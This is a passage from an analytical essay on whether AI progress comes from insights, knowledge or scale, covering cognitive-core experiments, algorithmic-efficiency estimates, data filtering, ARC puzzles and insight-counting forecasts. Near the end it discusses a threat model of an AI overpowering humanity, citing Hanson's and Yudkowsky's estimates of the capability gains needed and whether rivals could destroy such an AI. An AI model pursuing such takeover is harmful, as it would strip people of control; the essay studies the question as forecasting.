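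Sutton lists objects among the things that researchers should leave a system to discover for itself. He would expect a more general learner to catch up with enough practice, but a limit of 10,000 steps rules that out by design. A fairer test of his prediction would give every system a thousand times as many steps and include games in which the assumptions about objects are false.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has proposed building in something more general. His Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents as a possibly safer alternative to AI agents, would consider many theories about the world at once. It would give each theory a weight in proportion to

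probability of the data according to the theory × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. But A → B and B → A are about equally long, so if the system has only observed A and B, it should divide its confidence between them. This is useful because researchers can see from the divided confidence that they need an experiment.

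Goodman's learner also weighed theories by Bayes' rule, but it had only 691 to check. Nobody can list every possible theory of the world, so Scientist AI would train neural networks to propose theories roughly in proportion to the weight Bayes' rule gives each one. The designers would build in a standard for good beliefs, and the networks would have to learn to meet it. The proposal therefore differs from ordinary AI more in its training goal than in its machinery, and doesn't require the system to keep one explicit graph of the world.

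The main uncertainty is whether the networks would come close to that standard on real problems. Like Scientist AI's networks, pretrained networks that draw causal graphs replace a long search with a learned guess, and in the CausalArena tests FoundCause did much worse on real data than on simulations. If Scientist AI's networks had the same weakness, its estimates of its own uncertainty would also be unreliable, and it might assign high confidence to the direction of an arrow when it should request an experiment.

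## Whether reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge

Yudkowsky and Hanson should expect different results from a system that stores very few facts, so researchers can test this part of their dispute. If ability comes mostly from architecture, such a system should still reason well and learn quickly, as long as it can look things up. If ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, it should do badly even with good reference material.

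### The cognitive core

In June 2025 Karpathy, who later wrote *microgpt*, in effect bet on the first outcome. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he imagined it always running on every personal computer. It wouldn't store the exact date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up. *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same thing a few weeks earlier.

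Karpathy thinks today's models are so large because training makes them memorise the internet. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reports his explanation that ordinary text mixes examples of reasoning with facts, so a model that learns from the examples also absorbs the facts. He also suspects that the memories do harm because, as Global Advisors summarise his view, a model may rely on hazy recollections of its training data when it should be working the answer out.

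### How much room facts take up

Removing facts makes a model much smaller only if the facts take up much of its capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much they take up by training models on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose these facts at random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them.

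Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. A model with one billion parameters can therefore hold around two billion bits, or 250 megabytes. The facts about one person take 47 bits, including 16 for the date of birth, and the name and pronoun add about four more. The model therefore has room for roughly 40 million biographies.

Rarer facts are harder to store. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When the text also had seven useless words for every useful one, capacity fell by a further factor of twenty. Starting each useful passage with the name of its source, such as wikipedia.org, reduced that last loss to a factor of two.

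Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters could hold everything in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. But it also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about a trillion parameters, so a small model would have to look most of it up.

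These figures cover the parameters a model needs to store facts, but not those it needs to reason. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) describes models that reuse the same layers, which adds steps of computation without adding parameters. Their reasoning improved significantly, while the amount they could store hardly changed. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models of different sizes. Recall of facts kept improving with size, but the benefit of reasoning grew mainly between one billion and eight billion parameters. That fits Karpathy's guess of a few billion, although much of the growth came because larger models less often reasoned their way from a right answer to a wrong one.

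### Facts and procedures in the training data

Even if a model can reason without many facts, it may need to have seen many examples of reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such examples in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked each of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They then estimated how much each of five million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. They used an approximation because an exact figure would have required retraining the model without each document in turn.

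The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, and the most influential ones often gave the method as a formula or code.

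So the models had learned a method and weren't just retrieving answers, but they learned it from documents in which people had written it down. Hanson counted routines as part of what a mind knows, and a routine for finding slopes is a good example. The tasks were also very easy, and the experiment doesn't show whether a method learned for one kind of problem helps with another.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memories from a finished model with 7 billion parameters. Within a network's weights, some patterns affect its predictions on many kinds of text, while others matter only for a few particular passages. Merullo and colleagues deleted the second kind from three of the model's layers and tested it again:

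| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---:|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Reasoning and using looked-up text, the two abilities a cognitive core would need most, survived almost intact. Mathematics suffered more than factual recall, apparently because the model got worse at arithmetic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160, in the same words as before the edit, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

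Karpathy could reasonably reply that a core can use a calculator. A bigger problem for him is that the edited model lost only its word-for-word memories and some rarer facts, such as who runs a particular company. It kept most of its factual knowledge, so we can't tell how it would reason with almost none.

### Training models that know less

Researchers can also keep facts out of a model from the start. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, marked the factual phrases in their training text, such as names and dates, and did not penalise the model for failing to predict them. The model instead learned to produce a signal wherever a fact was needed. A search program then used the network's state at that point to find a phrase in an external store and insert it into the text. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced the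 general method with a more rigid kind of database.

Feldman's model had only 360 million parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it scored 21.7%, while an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 1.3%. With the store switched off, Feldman's model scored 0.5%, so the facts were in the store rather than in its parameters. With the store on, it also beat the published score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, but SimpleQA is meant to measure what models remember, and Feldman's model could look facts up.

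It did about as well as the ordinary model on tests of language understanding, which is evidence against the view that a model must memorise facts to understand language. Karpathy also hopes that a model without facts will have more room for reasoning. The results showed no clear sign of this, but models this small can't do much difficult reasoning anyway.

The experiment also shows that looking things up is a skill. When Feldman and colleagues forced the model to search before answering, its scores rose by up to 9.3 points, which means it had often failed to search when it should have. On questions about obscure people and things, most of its mistakes came from retrieving the wrong fact. To retrieve the right one, a core needs some knowledge of its own, such as enough about William the Conqueror to tell which of several Williams a question is about.

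Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) removed much more in *LittleLearner*. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, which children leave at about eleven, and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model trained on elementary-school text answered that it was "a cat with two faces".

The filtered model did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on elementary-school mathematics but much worse on anything more advanced. On eighth-grade problems, for children of thirteen or fourteen, it solved fewer than half as many, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Li and colleagues also trained smaller versions and found that size made almost no difference at this level. Giving the model three worked examples of each kind of problem did not help. Further training on more advanced material helped it only slightly,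 and helped the unfiltered model considerably more. Lenat would have predicted this, since he thought that knowing more speeds up learning.

Hanson could fairly cite this result in his favor, but it is weak evidence about the cognitive core. The filter removed algebra along with Schrödinger's cat, so the model lacked methods as well as facts. Yudkowsky could add that an ordinary eleven-year-old who has never seen algebra can learn it from a teacher. If this model can't, perhaps it is a poor learner. Li and colleagues note that larger models may be better at learning from examples in a prompt.

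### Small models on hard problems

Developers have made small models surprisingly good at reasoning. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters equals or beats several open models with 30 to 560 billion. It comes closest to the strongest large models in competition mathematics and programming, while the gap is wider on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the model's predecessor, half the size, trailed the leading models by 20 to 40 points on GPQA. Far smaller networks, such as the one in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), can do well on puzzles that need hardly any knowledge.

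We should expect this pattern if reasoning and knowledge are separable. But the predecessor began as a model trained mostly on mathematical text. Although it had learned little chemistry, it had been trained on an enormous number of solved problems, which makes it more like a mathematics specialist than a general reasoner that lacks facts.

A small model can also inherit knowledge from a large one through distillation. If a passage contains the word "five", a model trained on the text alone learns only that "five" came next. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, explains that a model trained to copy a larger one also learns the probability the larger model gave to every other word, including that "5" was nearly as likely. The smaller model directly receives estimates that the larger one needed a vast amount of text to form.

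Karpathy expects something similar to happen with training data. He wants large models to rewrite ordinary text into an ideal form for small ones. A core made this way might have only a billion parameters, but preparing its data would first require training a much larger model on text from the internet. The core's parameter count would therefore greatly understate the knowledge that went into it, and Hanson could say that it had inherited the kind of content he had in mind.

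Comparing scores on "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests has another weakness, because most tests measure some of both. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that models are more likely to recall a fact when they can reason before answering. Reasoning helped the weaker models most. A small model's low score on a factual test may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

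Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Puzzles made of abstract shapes mostly test fluid intelligence, which is close to what Chollet's definition is meant to capture. Vocabulary tests mostly test crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary usually keeps growing for decades.

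This suggests that fluid and crystallised intelligence depend on at least partly different things. But people who score well on one also tend to score well on the other, and Cattell thought that people use fluid intelligence to acquire the crystallised kind. Even a child solving an abstract puzzle already knows a great deal about shapes, counting and following instructions, so psychologists cannot test fluid intelligence in people who have no knowledge.

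Research on experts shows how easily knowledge can pass for general ability. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at chess positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. On the first attempt, the master put about sixteen pieces back in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, all three players remembered only a few.

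The master evidently didn't have a much better memory in general. He had learned to recognise thousands of common arrangements, so he could remember a group of pieces as a single item. A beginner couldn't make up for this with a library of chess positions, because he wouldn't see which features of the board to look up.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, though, and remembering a position is different from choosing a good move. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with much less of this kind of knowledge because it could search so fast. Human players may need stored patterns because they think slowly, and a faster system might not need them.

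GPQA, by David Rein and his colleagues, tested what is probably the closest human equivalent of a cognitive core: people who had, or were studying for, science doctorates and who answered questions outside their own field with free use of the web. They spent more than half an hour on each question but got only 34% right, when guessing would have got 25%. Specialists in the subject got 65%. These results exaggerate the difficulty of looking things up in ordinary work, because the question writers deliberately chose problems that a search engine would not solve. The non-specialists also had little time to learn a subject such as organic chemistry.

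### Results that would favour each side

If someone builds a working cognitive core, Karpathy will have been right that a model can reason well without storing many facts, but Yudkowsky may still be wrong. The core's ability might come from a few powerful ideas about learning, or from a hundred thousand procedures learned from worked examples, which Hanson would count as content.

Researchers could test the two claims separately. To test Karpathy's, they could train two large models on the same worked examples, keep most of the facts in an external store for one of them, and give both hard problems in medicine or law. If the model with the store does equally well, reasoning doesn't need many memorised facts. If it does worse even when it is given every relevant fact, reasoning must depend partly on having learned the facts in advance.

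A test of Yudkowsky's claim would be more like *LittleLearner*. Researchers would train systems with different designs on the same elementary-school text, give each one an algebra textbook, and measure how much algebra it learns. Li and colleagues tried only one basic design. If another design learned algebra from the textbook about as fast as a child does, that would be strong evidence for architecture. Hanson's view would gain support if every design did badly until its developers added thousands of solved algebra problems to the training data, and then did badly again at the next subject.

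## How much of AI's measured progress came from insights

Developers need far less compute to train a language model of a given ability than they did ten years ago. This reduction offers some evidence of how much ideas have mattered, and researchers have tried to work out what caused it.

### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain score and a later method needs a fifth as many, the later method is five times as efficient.

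The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold overall. But its statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for biases of this kind might reduce the total about tenfold.

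Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the saving at about sixfold a year. They first combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. On the same scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, so a year of better methods was worth as much as multiplying compute by

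e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The plausible range was 1 to 50, mainly because the 0.168 came from just three families of Llama models. In the newest family, extra compute raised capability less, so more of the observed progress had to come from better methods, and the estimate rose to twentyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) put the figure at 3.5-fold, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, but it relied on just two families of models to estimate the effect of compute.

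MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after initial training. One reader of the post thought figures near the bottom of that range were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but that they overstated algorithmic progress.

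Distillation can inflate measured efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train, which looks like a thirtyfold gain if you leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold improvement a year.

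Anson Ho, who worked on the first two estimates, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He prefers to call this software progress because it includes better data as well as better algorithms. Even a precise figure would therefore be a poor measure of how many good ideas researchers had.

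### One large change and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to divide the total among particular innovations. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

Most components mattered little. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate, for example, changed training efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer formula for each unit's output gave a 1.17-fold gain.

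The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the improvements made since 2017. If the separate effects multiplied, the loss would have been a factor of 3.55, but it was 1.33. They suggest that a network's components are designed to suit one another, so an old component does more harm in a new network than it did in the networks of its time.

Altogether, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network. Adding other research's generous estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenisation and one further design change raised the total to 76 times. That left a factor of about 290 in the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

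Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A/C^a

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the ideal loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. On these curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

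The other important change was the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made to the balance between model size and training text. It also matters more at larger scales, where the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues was further from the best balance. Extending both effects to the compute of a leading model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives these totals:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
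|---|---:|---:|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360× | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. A hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.)

That leaves a factor of 6.5 between this total and the 2024 estimate, which better data and other omitted innovations might explain.

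The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with curves that still matched the experiments at the small end. Epoch AI also objects that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. The curves can be partly checked at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. They give it a 77-fold advantage there, compared with 60-fold in the 2024 estimate and 10-fold to 50-fold "at large scale" in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The transformer's advantage was evidently large, though its exact size is unknown.

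### Insight that needs scale

This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In the 2011 debate he guessed that AI might be about ten insights away from surpassing humans, and perhaps only one or two important ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes account for most of the efficiency gains over a decade. The few smaller improvements they tested account for very little, though others they left out may explain some of the remaining gains. The researchers infer that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

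It's less clear that the transformer was one insight. Its inventors combined several existing ideas, including attention (the mechanism that weighs other tokens in the passage) and connections that let information skip a layer. The study counts these as a single change because it compares the whole transformer with an LSTM. A study that added the parts one at a time might have found five medium-sized improvements, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

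The result also implies that an insight's value depends on compute, which Yudkowsky did not expect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the 155-fold gain still came from the transformer.

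Researchers with little compute may also fail to recognise a good idea because its advantage looks modest in a small test. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale, and somebody would surely notice. More compute therefore makes certain insights both easier to find and more valuable.

Forethought thinks the study may underestimate the effect of scale. Gundlach's "everything else" includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both studies the gain grows with compute. The estimates don't agree very well, but they suggest that mixture-of-experts belongs with the other two ideas whose gains depend on scale.

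Gains that grow with scale also make the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and changes nothing else. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold (on Gundlach's figure), so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Someone who sees only the first number might wrongly infer that the developer keeps having new ideas.

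### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may account for much of the remaining progress. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project to find better ways of selecting training text, claimed that its best dataset made training ten times as efficient. Most older collections of web text differed from one another in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

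Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the progress that came from better recipes with the progress that came from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data did, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest recipe did.

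Patel and Han found that improvements in recipes and in data were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if their efficiency gains multiplied, the newest recipe and the newest data together would be 44 times as efficient. The measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the gains must overlap quite a lot when measured in compute.

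This seems to contradict Gundlach's study because the two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the switch to the transformer, the largest change in Gundlach's table. Both studies find that later improvements to the transformer have saved fairly little compute, at least in small models. Patel and Han add that many of these improvements were meant to keep very large training runs stable, or to make them possible at all, rather than to save compute.

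Better data only partly supports Hanson's view, because most of the newer collections didn't add knowledge that was missing from the web before. They are subsets of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. DataComp-LM's best dataset leaves out around 98% of the archive's text. This filtering improved the model, and the rule for choosing what to keep was a general method that someone had to invent. A good filter therefore resembles an insight about as much as it resembles accumulated knowledge.

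Filtering may also matter less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) filtered a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl in five ways. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. Large models could even learn from pages with shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

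Mohri and colleagues estimate from experiments with larger samples that training on the whole unfiltered archive might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations. That is at least a thousand times more than developers have used for any known model, so filters should remain useful for some time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a more gradual version of the same trend. In one collection, the best choice shifted from keeping the top 3% of documents towards the top 10% as compute increased.

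So the transformer helps more as compute grows, while filtering helps less. Patel and Han's experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, so it probably exaggerates how much data curation matters for the largest models. It also leaves out human experts' work, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* attributes reinforcement learning's success partly to data too, because the method had little to reward until ordinary training produced models that sometimes got the answer right.

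### Puzzles that stored knowledge should not solve

Another way to look for insight is to use a test where knowledge helps very little, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

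In 2025 Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up, reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their network had only 27 million parameters and was trained on no text. Its design, based on the brain, paired a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. The result looked like a case of good design beating a large stock of knowledge.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, examined the network in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The network scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the testers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score changed by only about five percentage points. A loop that repeatedly fed the network's answer back in for improvement contributed much more to the score. The network also learned mainly from the worked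 examples in the test puzzles, and practice on other puzzles added fairly little.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025), is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that improves its answer over many rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Repeated improvement is a simple idea that achieves a lot with few parameters, so Yudkowsky's side can fairly count these results in its favour. But Wang and colleagues had credited the wrong idea, and it took careful experiments to find the right one. Both networks also relied on people to produce hundreds of altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. These copies teach the network something a person already knows, that a rule doesn't depend on the particular colours or on which way up the grid is. Neither network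 can do much besides the kinds of puzzle it has practised.

Large general models have since done far better. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own testing. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games, but the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

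*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the record of the game so far that the model can consult.

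The 37-point difference came from the design of the surrounding system, not from knowledge in the model's parameters, which were the same in both tests. But managing context well sounds more like good engineering than a deep insight. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is much harder to explain, because outsiders don't know how much of it came from new training methods, more compute or practice on similar games.

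### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, when DeepMind published it. The program learned Go without human games, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky thought this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. People had spent centuries developing the tactics of Go, and DeepMind discarded them all and got a better player. He summed up his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He expected Hanson to reply that the real world, unlike Go, contains many facts that are slow to learn, and he proposed that they write down this assumption and watch for evidence against it.

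Hanson answered that the result was only weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. He had claimed that a system with broad abilities would need a great deal of content.

Both positions can still be defended, partly because the two men meant different things. AlphaGo Zero started without human knowledge of Go, but it still needed knowledge, which it built up in millions of parameters. Along the way, it rediscovered many standard human openings. This shows that a system needn't inherit its knowledge if practice is easy and the winner is always clear, but not that a good architecture can do without knowledge.

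Later systems for broader tasks have mostly supported Hanson's view. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II began by imitating human players, and language models begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Whose predictions held up

In 2023 a reader of the whole debate went through it looking for predictions that later events could settle. The resulting review judged each one by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised. Other readers disputed several of the verdicts:

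| Question | Verdict | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No, as Yudkowsky said | Few disagreed |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably, as Yudkowsky said | Few disagreed |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as Hanson said | Developers mostly train new systems from scratch |
| Would a better algorithm help rival projects too? | Yes, as Hanson said | Yudkowsky may have meant something else |
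| Would progress need much more compute? | Yes, as Hanson said | Better algorithms could have gone far on old computers |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Unclear | The most useful systems imitate people, so Hanson was right |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Unclear | GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mainly in scale |

The review concluded that Hanson had done slightly better, though someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

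The dispute about sharing depends on what counts as sharing. The review pointed out that developers can combine two image generators by averaging their parameters. Readers replied that this works for language models too, but only if both started as copies of the same partly trained network. Models that different companies trained separately are still about as hard to merge as Yudkowsky expected.

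In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. One reader defended the general idea by imagining that someone sent either modern chips or the paper on transformers back to 2008. With the chips, researchers might still have taken years to invent the transformer, but with the paper, they might have made rapid progress on the computers they had.

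Gundlach and colleagues' curves allow a rough test of the second case. A desktop computer performing ten billion operations a second completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ in a month. With that much compute, the transformer would have been only about nine times as efficient as an LSTM. The paper alone would therefore have helped a researcher with a desktop about as much as a few years of falling hardware prices. But as the reader noted, it would also have given people a reason to buy many more computers, and the transformer's advantage would have grown with the added compute.

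Another reader observed that a laptop can run a language model that took a large data centre to train. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that thinking takes little computing power, and finding the right parameters takes far more. The review's writer answered that models small enough for a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky's imagined mind presumably could.

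The question about insights was the hardest to score. The review cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements. That sounds like Hanson's account of innovation. A reader thought those improvements were mostly the engineering needed to train a bigger model, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within a few years using very simple code and at most two new ideas. Gundlach's study, published two years later, suggests the reader was right about the small improvements and the review was right about compute.

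## What the dispute implies for forecasting general intelligence

Hanson's twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would together make it about a million times more powerful. That is six orders of magnitude, far short of the more than twenty he thought an AI would need to take over the world.

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected, he reasoned that because the world has nearly ten billion people, a system able to overpower them would need to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person. It would presumably start out far less capable than one person, and a total increase of twenty orders of magnitude takes about 66 doublings.

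Yudkowsky expected only two to six orders of magnitude of improvement between an AI's critical point and nanotechnology. That is 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough even at the top of that range. With nanotechnology, an AI could presumably keep growing by building more hardware, without needing many more ideas.

The calculation gives no date, because it leaves out how long each insight takes to find.

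### What each view predicts

The three answers to Yudkowsky's question lead to different expectations:

| | Insight | Knowledge | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| When general intelligence arrives | When someone finds the missing ideas, perhaps soon or perhaps very late | When systems have acquired enough knowledge | When developers can afford enough compute |
| How suddenly | Possibly very suddenly | Gradually for any one system | Smoothly, in step with spending |
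| Whether one project gets far ahead | Yes, if it keeps its ideas secret | Probably not, because rivals can share or buy knowledge | Only if it can spend far more than its rivals |

The knowledge view is also compatible with fast progress. Hanson thought the whole AI industry might grow very quickly if systems improved by sharing content. He also thought history gave some reason to expect that sometime in the next century the economy would begin a transition, lasting several years, to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster.

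Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if an AI took two years to become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson objected that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was hard but not unheard of. The two therefore disagreed less about speed than about whether one project would leave everyone else behind.

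### Counting insights

If general intelligence depends on a certain number of insights, one way to forecast it is to count them. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed major insights from the history of AI and built a model to estimate how long the rest would take. According to Epoch AI's 2022 review of forecasts, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and assumes that researchers will keep finding them at the average rate since 1945.

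Suppose researchers have found 150 insights and find three more each year. If those 150 are 75% of the total, there are 50 left, which will take about 17 years. If they are half of the total, there are 150 left, which will take 50 years. In general, if researchers have already found a fraction f of the insights, the wait in years is

(150 ÷ 3) × (1/f − 1).

If f is 10%, the wait is 450 years. Historians of AI can estimate the 150 and the rate of three a year, but they can't find f in the historical record, and the wait depends mostly on f.

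The model lets users enter their own guess or use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the total is enormous. In this example, the distribution sets the probability that the total exceeds n at (150/n)^a. A smaller exponent a makes very large totals more likely:

| Exponent a | Chance that at least half have been found | Median total | Median wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 50 years |
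| 0.5 | 29% | 600 | 150 years |
| 0.2 | 13% | 4,800 | 1,550 years |

The forecast that Epoch AI lists for the Median Group's model roughly matches an exponent of 0.2. It gives a 4% chance of general or transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Someone who preferred an exponent of 1 could use the same list of discoveries and expect success this century.

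Epoch AI also questions the assumption of a steady rate. Researchers may have found the easy insights first, in which case the rest will take longer. But more money and researchers may also speed up discovery. At six insights a year, the 17-year wait in the first example falls to about eight years.

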